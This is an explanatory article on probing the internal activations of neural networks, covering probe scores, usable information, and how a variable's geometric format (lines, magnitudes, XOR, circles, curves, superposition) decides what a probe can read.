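# Probing Opaque AI Models: Which Internal Variables Can Be Found, and How Their Format Decides It

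## What is a probe, and what does its score measure?

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read one property of an input from the internal activity of a larger neural network. The network might be a language model processing a sentence, and the property might be whether the sentence is true. The probe receives only the numbers that the network computes, not the sentence itself, and researchers check how well it predicts the property from those numbers.

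People use probes because neural networks are opaque. A network computes its answer by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, using fixed numbers called weights that were set in training. Someone who has all the weights can follow every multiplication and still not know whether the network keeps track of, say, who is speaking in a dialogue. The output is of limited help, because at each step a language model produces only a set of probabilities for the next word or word fragment. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists information beyond those probabilities that probes have recovered from inside language models, including the grammatical tree of a sentence and, in some cases, the correct answer to a question that the model gets wrong.

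The name "probe" dates from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted simple classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many different points. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method in language research, tentatively traces the practice to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Neuroscientists were decoding variables from recordings of neurons well before that.

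A network is made of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes the result on. The list at one layer for one input is called that layer's activations. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, so 768 dimensions for the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, produces one such list for every token (a word or word fragment) at every layer, so an experimenter has to pick both a token position and a layer. A variable is a quantity that takes different values on different inputs and that the model may track, such as a count, a position or a yes/no property.

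### Running the experiment

A standard test case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on nothing but lists of moves from the board game Othello. It receives moves and predicts legal next moves. Nobody ever shows it a board. The obvious variable to look for is the state of the board, and an experimenter would go about it like this:

1. Choose the variable and a rule for labelling it. Here it could be whether a given square is empty after the latest move, which a short program can work out from the moves.
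2. Collect inputs on which the variable takes different values, and label them. Belinkov keeps this probing dataset strictly apart from the dataset that trained the model, because the score depends on both.
3. Run the model on each input and save the activations at one layer. The model stays frozen: its weights do not change, and no training signal flows back into it from the probe.
4. Fit the probe on one part of the saved pairs of activations and labels, keeping a second part for tuning its settings.
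5. Score the probe on the remaining part, which neither the fitting nor the tuning has touched.
6. Do it all again at the next layer, which gives a curve of scores by depth.

The held-out data in step 5 matters because activations are long lists of numbers, and a probe with one weight per entry can fit a small dataset perfectly by luck. An extreme case is Inception v3, an image classifier whose first few layers produce a few million numbers per image. Alain and Bengio gave the probe a fixed random subset of these, partly to save storage and partly to avoid overfitting, which would make the probe's score meaningless.

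Most probes are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the activations. For a yes/no variable the usual choice is logistic regression:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each entry, $b$ is an offset, and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability that the answer is yes. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average cross-entropy over the $n$ training examples, with $y_i$ equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

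$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\,\big]$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe divides the space in two with a flat boundary perpendicular to $w$. For more than two classes, Alain and Bengio used one weighted sum per class and a softmax, which turns the sums into probabilities. The fitting problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

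For a numerical variable, such as the latitude of a named city, the common choice is ridge regression. The prediction is $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$, and fitting minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with many correlated inputs tends to end up with huge weights that cancel each other on the training data and predict poorly on other data. The experimenter chooses $\lambda$ using the tuning data.

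Nonlinear probes can also combine activations with one another. A quadratic probe adds the products $h_i h_j$ to the activations before taking the weighted sum. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network that, in its simplest form, computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With enough hidden units, an MLP can approximate practically any function of the activations. This flexibility is useful, but it also means that the probe, rather than the model, may have learned to compute the variable.

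### AUC and R²

For yes/no variables, many papers report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true sentences the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false sentences 0.6 and 0.3. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs (0.4 loses to 0.6), so AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe classifies only three of the five sentences correctly. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so a probe can rank well and still be badly calibrated for use as an alarm.

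For numerical variables the usual score is R², the share of the variable's variance that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

If the true values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean $\bar{y}$ is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 20. A probe that predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8 has squared errors that add up to 2, so its R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that always predicts 5 has an R² of 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data.

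*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that an R² of 0.6 has no fixed meaning, because a few shallow features of the input may predict the variable equally well without the model. A score therefore needs a comparison, and the right comparison depends on what the score is taken to measure. The natural interpretation, that it measures how much information about the variable the layer contains, is wrong, or at least useless.

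### Why presence of information is the wrong question

Alain and Bengio's original paper shows the problem. They probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the category of the photograph. A linear probe's error rate was 99% on the raw pixels, 77% after the eighth of the network's sixteen blocks, and 31% after the last, with an almost unbroken decline in between. These results make it look as if the network gathers information about the category as it goes.

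It cannot be doing that. Everything in the network comes from the pixels, and a calculation on the pixels cannot add facts about the photograph. Information theory has an exact version of this. The mutual information between a variable $T$ and some data $R$ is the drop in uncertainty about $T$ that comes from knowing $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, in bits. The data-processing inequality states that for an input $S$ and any layer $f_\ell$ computed from it,

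$$I(T; f_\ell(S)) \le I(T;S)$$

A probe's error falls in later layers even though those layers can only keep or lose information, so the lower error means the information has become easier for the probe to use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion next to the same image file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person would recognize the lion only in the photograph.

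Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pushed the argument to its end. Their subject was BERT, a language model from Google that many early probing papers studied. Assume that BERT never gives two different sentences exactly the same activations. Then one could in principle run it backwards and get the sentence out again, and applying the inequality in both directions gives

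$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S)$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, regardless of what BERT has learned. If probing estimates that amount of information, we know the answer before running the experiment.

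In 2020 the assumption was informal and rested on how unlikely it is for two long lists of real numbers to coincide. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most chatbots, two different prompts produce different final activations with probability one. The distance between the two activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. It is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. One example of weights that separate the two prompts rules out the first option. Random initial weights have probability zero of falling in the zero-volume set, and gradient descent does not move them there. The group also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the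 same final activation.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because several of their components map different numbers to the same result. They are invertible only on the restricted set of inputs that real text can produce. The proof also treats activations as real numbers, whereas computers round them, and Nikolaou and colleagues name quantisation (coarse rounding to save memory) as a way to create collisions. Even with these limits, activations are probably lossless for practical purposes, so a probe still doesn't measure whether information is present.

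*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from activations to the model's next-token probabilities. If that holds, the full list of output probabilities also uniquely determines the prompt, so the observation that activations hold more than the output must mean that the information is easier to extract from activations.

Information can be present in a model's activations and still take a lot of computation to extract, as attempts to recover a model's input from them show. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) took GPT-2's last-layer activations for ten-token snippets of web text and searched, token by token, for the input that would reproduce them. With a large search budget, the method recovered 97.5% of the snippets exactly, at about 27 seconds per token on one graphics processor. With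 a quarter of the baseline's search steps, it recovered roughly 14%. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues is faster, at 0.65 seconds per token in the same comparison, but it also has to run the model on one candidate after another, which a weighted sum of the activations cannot do.

### Usable information

Probes measure how easily a given kind of predictor can extract the variable. Hewitt illustrates this with three boxes in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*. Each box takes a 3SAT problem, a logical formula over $n$ yes/no variables, and the task is to find values that make the formula true. There are $2^n$ combinations, and nobody knows a fast method that always works.

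The gold box prints a solution whenever there is one. The unk box also solves the problem, but prints the solution in the made-up words "blep" and "fren". A coin flip when the box was built decided which word means 1. The id box prints a different serial number for every problem.

Mutual information does not distinguish these boxes from a plain copy of the problem, because with unlimited computing power one could look up which problem belongs to a serial number and then solve it. But the unk box has nearly solved the problem, while the id box has not started. An observer of the unk box needs only a few solved examples to learn which word means 1. Hewitt thinks that neural networks are often like the unk box, and that the probe is the decoder that translates its words.

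Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a formula. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for instance all logistic probes. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

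The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the drop from the uncertainty without $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The family must include predictors that ignore $X$, as a probe does when its weights are zero, so the result is never negative.

Usable information can depend heavily on the probe family $\mathcal{V}$, as a toy case shows. Suppose a layer has two independent activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the variable is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The mutual information is one bit, because the activations determine the variable. But the logistic probe with the lowest cross-entropy assigns every input a probability of one half, so the usable information for that family is zero. If the probe also receives the product $h_1 h_2$ as an input, the variable is a weighted sum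 of the inputs, $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_1h_2$, and the usable information rises to one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the formula gives R² times the variance of the variable, so the R² of a linear probe measures usable information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no information to an intercepted message but makes it readable. The falling error in ResNet-50 is another example of this increase.

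A rise in usable information shows that a layer has made the variable easier to extract, but even random weights can do some of that. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Researchers disagree over which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues define probing as estimating mutual information, so they argue for the strongest probe available, since a weaker one underestimates the information present. Their own data show that this definition is hard to apply. For Basque parts of speech, they estimated that BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, against 0.29 for embeddings of the isolated word. The true values cannot be in that order, because BERT's activations determine which word it is and so carry at least as much information as the word's embedding. They attribute the reversal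 to limited training data, and they end by calling for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction", which they say is lacking, with the possible exception of work by Xu and colleagues. If the goal is to measure ease, restricting the probe is appropriate, because the restriction defines what counts as easy.

The drawback is that the answer depends on the observer. If someone invented a better probe, the network would seem to represent more than before, even though it hadn't changed. Hewitt suggests either accepting this or saying that the better method was always possible, so any probe gives only a lower bound. The second reply is more useful when a probe fails. According to Belinkov's review, several early papers took low accuracy as a sign that the network does not represent the property. But if the layer is lossless and the input determines the variable, as the moves determine an Othello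 board, the information must be present and the probe has failed to extract it.

### Decodable, stored in a format, used

A probing paper might claim that a variable can be decoded, that the model stores it in a particular format, or that the model uses it. People tend to confuse these three claims.

A variable is decodable if a stated class of probe predicts it on held-out inputs better than a stated baseline. This is a narrow claim that makes sense only when its details are given. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone making the claim should specify the model, the place in the model, the variable and the data, then show that some linear map from activations to labels keeps the expected error below a declared tolerance. Small changes in these details can greatly change the result. On Othello-GPT, linear probes reached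 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", and 99% when they were "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player to move and those of the opponent.

A claim about a variable's format is a claim about its geometry, such as whether it lies along a line or around a circle. A good probe score does not establish that geometry, because a flexible MLP can succeed on almost any layout, and even a linear probe can succeed on layouts that are not lines. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week around a circle, as Lee and colleagues report for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A linear probe for "early in the week" would do well, because a straight cut can separate Monday to Wednesday from the other days.

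A model uses a variable if later steps in its computation depend on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, mentions "leftover" information, which earlier processing has produced but no later step accesses. A probe can read this information as easily as information the model uses, and it can't distinguish the two because it is trained on saved activations without using the model's output. To test for use, one has to change the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes as predicted.

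Hewitt argues that it is worth knowing what can easily be extracted from a network, even if the current model doesn't use it, because people adapt networks and build them into other systems. That is reasonable for someone choosing a network to build on. It is less helpful for explaining why an opaque model behaved as it did, since a variable can be perfectly decodable without having influenced the behavior.

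## In what formats can a model store a variable?

How well a linear probe can read a yes/no variable depends on the format in which the model stores it. The probe can read the variable perfectly if the model stores it along a line, but may do no better than guessing if the model stores it as one of two distances from a centre, even though the activations still determine the answer.

Very flexible probes do not solve this problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allowed arbitrary nonlinear maps between activations and an algorithm's variables, and found a perfect match even in language models with random weights. It is more informative to ask which formats are plausible and which simple probe reads each one. The toy examples below have no noise, so their scores are exact.

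### A direction

In the simplest format, every variable has a fixed vector, and the variable's value sets how much of that vector goes into the activations:

$$h = \sum_i z_i a_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of variable $i$ and $a_i$ is its vector. Suppose two variables have the vectors $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the values 2 and 5. The activations are $2a_1 + 5a_2 = (5, 4)$. A linear probe with weights $b_1 = (1, -0.75)$ returns $5 - 3 = 2$, the value of the first variable. The second variable doesn't affect this result, because $b_1$ is perpendicular to $a_2$, so the probe's R² is 1. For a yes/no variable, the same weighted sum gives an AUC of 1.

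The probe's weights in this example do not point along $a_1$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore distinguishes a variable's representation vector from its probe vector. The representation vectors of different variables can overlap heavily, as long as each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other variables' representation vectors. A variable carried by a single neuron is a special case where its representation vector points along one entry of the list.

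The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally work this way. Its best-known statement, by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but hardly anything could refute the weak one, since its defender can reply that the failing feature wasn't among the "some". Use of the term has still grown, from 11 new papers in 2023 to 447 in 2025 by Lee and colleagues' count, and many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

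Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. The survey lists linear results for sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning and truthfulness, among others. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) compared linear and nonlinear probes in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations, and trained probes to name the relation. Linear probes were almost perfect and nonlinear probes did no better, as we would expect if the relations lie along directions.

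Their evidence for a tidier geometry, with "above" and "below" as exact opposites, is weaker. At layer 24, these two relations were 63° from being opposites, and "in front" and "behind" were 84° off, almost a right angle. The errors shrank to 12° and 6° only after the group projected the activations onto the few directions along which they vary most, and the projection itself may account for some of the improvement.

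Linear structure also has limits that nobody has fully explained. Lee and colleagues report a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which a linear map could predict a country's capital from the country, but not a company's chief executive from the company. The difference seemed to correlate with how often the two names occur together in the training text. They also point out that the mathematical arguments for linear structure concern a model's last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

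*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the transformer architecture itself favours storing variables as directions. Attention moves information between token positions by multiplying activations by a fixed matrix, and the last step of the model multiplies them by another matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Both operations are linear. Suppose a later component receives a variable through such a matrix, as the weighted sum $w^\top h$ of the activations $h$. Two contexts in which the variable has the same value must then give the same sum, so their activations can differ only at right angles to $w$. The variable's values are therefore distinguished along the same direction, $w$, in every context.

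The theorem is limited because its conclusion is close to its assumption. It shows that if a linear operation can decode a variable, the variable has a linear format. It does not establish which variables a model passes through linear operations. Transformers also contain MLP blocks, which are nonlinear and could read a variable in some other format.

In one experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained to divide numbers in arithmetic that wraps around at 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear last step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20% (guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%). In some training runs the model still arranged the numbers in circles, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs. So a linear last step seems to push a model towards linear formats, and a nonlinear one seems to leave it free to use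 others.

### Magnitude on a shared axis

A model could store two yes/no variables on a single axis, using the sign for one and the size for the other:

$$h = s \cdot m, \qquad s \in \{-1, 1\},\; m \in \{1, 2\}$$

Suppose the activation is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Variable A is the sign of the activation, and a threshold at zero reads it perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Variable B is true for −1 and 1 and false for −2 and 2. Both true cases score higher than −2 and lower than 2, so the raw activation ranks two of the four true–false pairs correctly and gets an AUC of 0.5. Changing the sign of the weight doesn't help. A logistic probe would learn a weight of zero and assign every input a probability of one half.

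The square of the activation is 1 for the true cases and 4 for the false ones, so a quadratic probe with a threshold at 2.5 reads B perfectly. A small MLP can also read it, because $|h| = \mathrm{ReLU}(h) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ needs only two hidden units. An MLP block inside a transformer could do the same computation in one step, so the model can easily use some formats that a linear probe can't read. With more dimensions, the corresponding quantity is the squared distance from a centre, which is a sum of squares.

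Accuracy can hide this failure. The rule "B is true if $h$ is above −1.5" is right for three of the four values, and its 75% accuracy against a 50% baseline would make the variable seem partly linear.

Magnitude can also separate several variables that share a direction. Suppose one activation is $h = d_1 + d_2/10$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are independent random digits. If the digits are 3 and 7, the activation is 3.7. A linear probe has an R² of 0.99 for the first digit but only 0.01 for the second, because nearly all the variation in $h$ comes from the first. Reading the second digit means finding the first and subtracting it from $h$.

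In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a version of this in trained networks and called it an onion representation. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and carry a single list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The task was to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Hidden states ranged from 48 to 1,024 numbers. Every network solved the task, and the smallest got 95% of sequences exactly right.

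The group first looked for a separate linear subspace for the symbol at each position. They trained a search method to find these subspaces, replaced the contents of some of them with contents from another sequence, and checked whether the network then produced the sequence that the swap should give. This failed in the small networks, as did a search for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. They then noticed that in a small network the gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the state, closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. Each symbol would therefore enter at its own scale. To test this, they changed symbol A at position $j$ into symbol B with

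$$h' = h + s_j\,(e_B - e_A)$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are learned vectors for the symbols and the scale $s_j$ depends only on the position. The mean accuracies over five runs were as follows.

| Size of hidden state | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Scaling by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
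| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks seem to have only the magnitude code, and separate subspaces appear as the hidden state grows. Failing to find linear subspaces doesn't prove there are none, but the search succeeded on small control networks of another design, so the method probably isn't too weak to find them. This is good evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis, but much weaker evidence about language models, because the networks are tiny and must fit nine symbols into as few as 48 numbers.

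### XOR of two directions

A variable can also depend on whether two other variables agree, as in the earlier toy case where a logistic probe had no usable information. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ each be −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the variable be their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when they differ.

No linear rule gets all four corners right. Such a rule would need the score $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b$ to be positive at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and adding those two scores gives $2b > 0$. It would also need the score to be zero or less at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which gives $2b \le 0$, a contradiction. A linear rule therefore gets at least one corner wrong, so its accuracy is at most 75%. The rule "true unless $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1" achieves this. The AUC is 0.5 for every direction, as it was for magnitude.

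With values of −1 and 1, the product $h_1h_2$ is enough to determine the variable, since it is negative exactly when the two activations differ. XOR is also the magnitude format along the diagonal: $h_1 + h_2$ is 0 when the variable is true and −2 or 2 when it is false. The square of this sum is $2 + 2h_1h_2$, so a quadratic probe can read both formats. But if the variable is true when an odd number of three activations are positive, products of pairs are useless and the probe needs $h_1h_2h_3$.

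The ceiling of 75% also depends on the data. Suppose the corner $(-1,-1)$ makes up only 1% of the inputs. The rule "true unless both are 1" is wrong only there, so it scores 99%, and the variable looks like a direction although the model's layout hasn't changed. Disc colour in Othello-GPT is probably the same kind of combination of two variables, since a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move.

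### Circles and curves

Some variables have a natural cycle. Number the weekdays from $d = 0$ for Monday to $d = 6$ for Sunday and place them on a circle:

$$h = \big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\big)$$

A linear probe trained to predict the day number gets an R² of about 0.66. It predicts 2 for Monday (day 0) and 4 for Sunday (day 6), because the two days are neighbours on the circle and a linear function can't put them at opposite ends of a scale. Two linear probes trained to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle each get an R² of 1, and their outputs together determine the angle and therefore the exact day number.

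A linear probe's score on the same layout can be perfect, mediocre or poor, depending on how the experimenter labels the days. A line can separate any single day from the rest, because the seven points are the corners of a convex shape. It can also separate any run of consecutive days. But if the label is "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", no line classifies more than five of the seven days correctly.

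In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such layouts in language models. They first defined when a two-dimensional variable is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as "poodle" and "beagle" might be. A circle is irreducible because the cosine constrains the sine and both are usually non-zero.

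Real activations rarely meet such definitions exactly, so the group measured how close each candidate came. They took the candidates from clusters of similar directions found by a sparse autoencoder (explained in the next section). In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century were arranged in order around circles, as were the days and months in the language model Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

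Engels and colleagues accept that a circle is linear in one sense, because it lies in a plane and linear probes can read its two coordinates. Their result contradicts the idea that every variable is one-dimensional, but it does not rule out that models add variables together as vectors.

It is less clear whether the weekdays form a continuous circle. An experimenter observes seven clusters of activations and draws the ring through them. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation towards the day before, which would fit a ring that also represents the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same shifts, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused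 shifts of similar size.

They then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and pushed the activations halfway along the ring to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push in a direction outside the plane of the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours. Time of day appears to have its own direction, and the ring's apparent record of it appears to be a side effect.

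Two other results also suggest that the space between the days is empty. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activations mostly stayed near the angle of one of them and moved 21–27% closer to the centre. This suggests that the angle identifies the day and the radius reflects how definite it is. Small changes to the activations also affected later layers less at the seven days than between them. This result is harder to interpret, because the output scores for the weekday names cause part of the pattern and nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity indicates which activations occur naturally.

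This is a reason to probe for the weekday as one of seven classes rather than as an angle. Gupta and colleagues warn that weekdays are already discrete, so a continuous variable such as colour may behave differently.

A count is closer to continuous, and models may store one on an open curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. If a 50-character line already has 42 characters, "tin" still fits but "aluminum" does not. The model receives only tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to track how many characters the line contains.

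The model stores the character count along a twisting curve, not a line. The average layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 follow this curve. Capturing 95% of the curve's variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe on the activations after the first layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² does not show that a model stores a variable along a line.

A linear score can be good even when the activations lie on a curve. For example, the points $(t/10, \cos t, \sin t)$ form a helix, yet ten times the first entry is exactly $t$. The score of 0.985 also leaves room for errors that matter to the task. If the counts ranged evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

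According to Gurnee and colleagues, the curve helps the model tell counts apart without using many dimensions. On a straight line, one threshold can separate high counts from low counts but can't single out 42, because 42 lies between its neighbours. Giving each count its own dimension would solve that but would take 150 dimensions. On a curve that bends through a few dimensions, each stretch of counts sticks out a little, as each weekday does on the circle. Attention heads can then rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that the two match near the end of the line.

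The group's interventions supported this. Deleting the subspace that contains the curve made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and changed them little elsewhere. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### Superposition

Each example so far has had enough dimensions for its variables. A language model probably tracks far more variables than it has dimensions, and it could fit them in by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This can work because only a few of the variables are active (non-zero) on any one input.

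Take three variables in a plane, with directions at −30, 0 and 30 degrees. One variable is active at a time, with a strength $r$ anywhere between 0 and 1, so the activations form three rays from the origin:

$$h = r\,(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi), \qquad \varphi \in \{-30^\circ, 0^\circ, 30^\circ\}$$

No line separates the middle ray from the two outer rays. If two points lie on different outer rays at the same strength $r$, their midpoint lies on the middle ray at strength $r\cos 30^\circ$, or about $0.87r$. A linear probe's score at the midpoint is the average of its scores at the two outer points, so a probe that correctly classifies both outer points as negative will wrongly classify the midpoint as negative too. When the rays are equally likely and strengths are uniform, the best direction has an AUC of about 0.64.

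The angle, however, identifies the ray exactly. A linear probe with three classes can compute the three weighted sums $a_i^\top h$ and pick the largest, since the sum is $r$ for the active variable and at most $0.87r$ for the others. It can therefore tell which of the three variables is active, even though a linear yes/no probe can't tell whether it is the middle one. A quadratic yes/no probe can, by comparing the square of the second activation with about 0.07 times the square of the first.

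The problem arises only because the strength varies. If the strength were always 1, the first activation would be 1 on the middle ray and 0.87 on the others, and a threshold between those two values would be enough to identify the middle ray.

When several variables are active together, they interfere with each other's probes. A probe vector $b_i$ gives

$$b_i^\top h = z_i\,(b_i^\top a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i^\top a_j)$$

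and the sum on the right is unwanted. Suppose up to $k$ of $m$ variables are active, with values between −1 and 1, and the error has to stay below $\varepsilon$ in the worst case. It is then enough for each overlap $b_i^\top a_j$ to stay below roughly $\varepsilon/k$, which is possible in about $k^2\log m$ dimensions for a fixed $\varepsilon$. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes cannot do much better, since they need at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions. A nonlinear method that searches for a sparse combination of directions adding up to $h$ needs only about $k\log(m/k)$.

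A variable can therefore have a direction even when a linear probe cannot read it. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation (having a direction) from linear accessibility (being readable by a linear probe), and observe that earlier work often treated them as the same thing.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formulas for a million variables, of which 100 are active. The nonlinear formula gives about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096. These figures assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal 1, so they only illustrate how differently the two formulas grow.

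The worst case may also be too gloomy. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, assumes random directions and asks how often a linear readout fails on a given set of active variables. The interference terms then have mixed signs and largely cancel, and without other noise a sufficient number of dimensions is

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

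where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. This grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. The constants still matter, though. For a million variables, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 100 active variables would need about 15,000 dimensions by this formula, and 4,096 dimensions would be enough for 26. The formula is conservative, so the true limit is probably higher, but nobody knows how many variables are active at once in a real model. A trained model's directions aren't random either. It's therefore hard to say from theory alone how much superposition hurts linear probes in practice.

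Barin-Pacela and colleagues are most concerned with combinations of variables that did not occur in the probe's training data. The three rays can show the problem. Call the strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, from −30 to 30 degrees, and let two variables now be active at a time. The second activation is then

$$h_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_3 - z_1)$$

The probe is trained to detect whether $z_1$ exceeds 0.5. Its training data pair $z_1$ with $z_2$ and $z_2$ with $z_3$, but never $z_1$ with $z_3$. On these data the rule "$h_2$ is below −0.25" is always right, because $z_3$ is zero whenever $z_1$ is not. The rule can fail when $z_1$ and $z_3$ are both nonzero. For example, when $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.8$, $h_2$ is −0.05, so the probe wrongly classifies $z_1$ as not exceeding 0.5. If $z_1$ and $z_3$ are both uniform between 0 and 1, accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, and the probe misses three quarters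 of the cases where $z_1$ exceeds 0.5.

No probe can fully correct this in two dimensions. The strengths $(0.6, 0, 0.5)$ and $(0.1, 0.87, 0)$ produce practically the same activations, but the answer is yes for the first and no for the second. With more dimensions, sparse combinations become distinguishable, and a nonlinear method can recover them.

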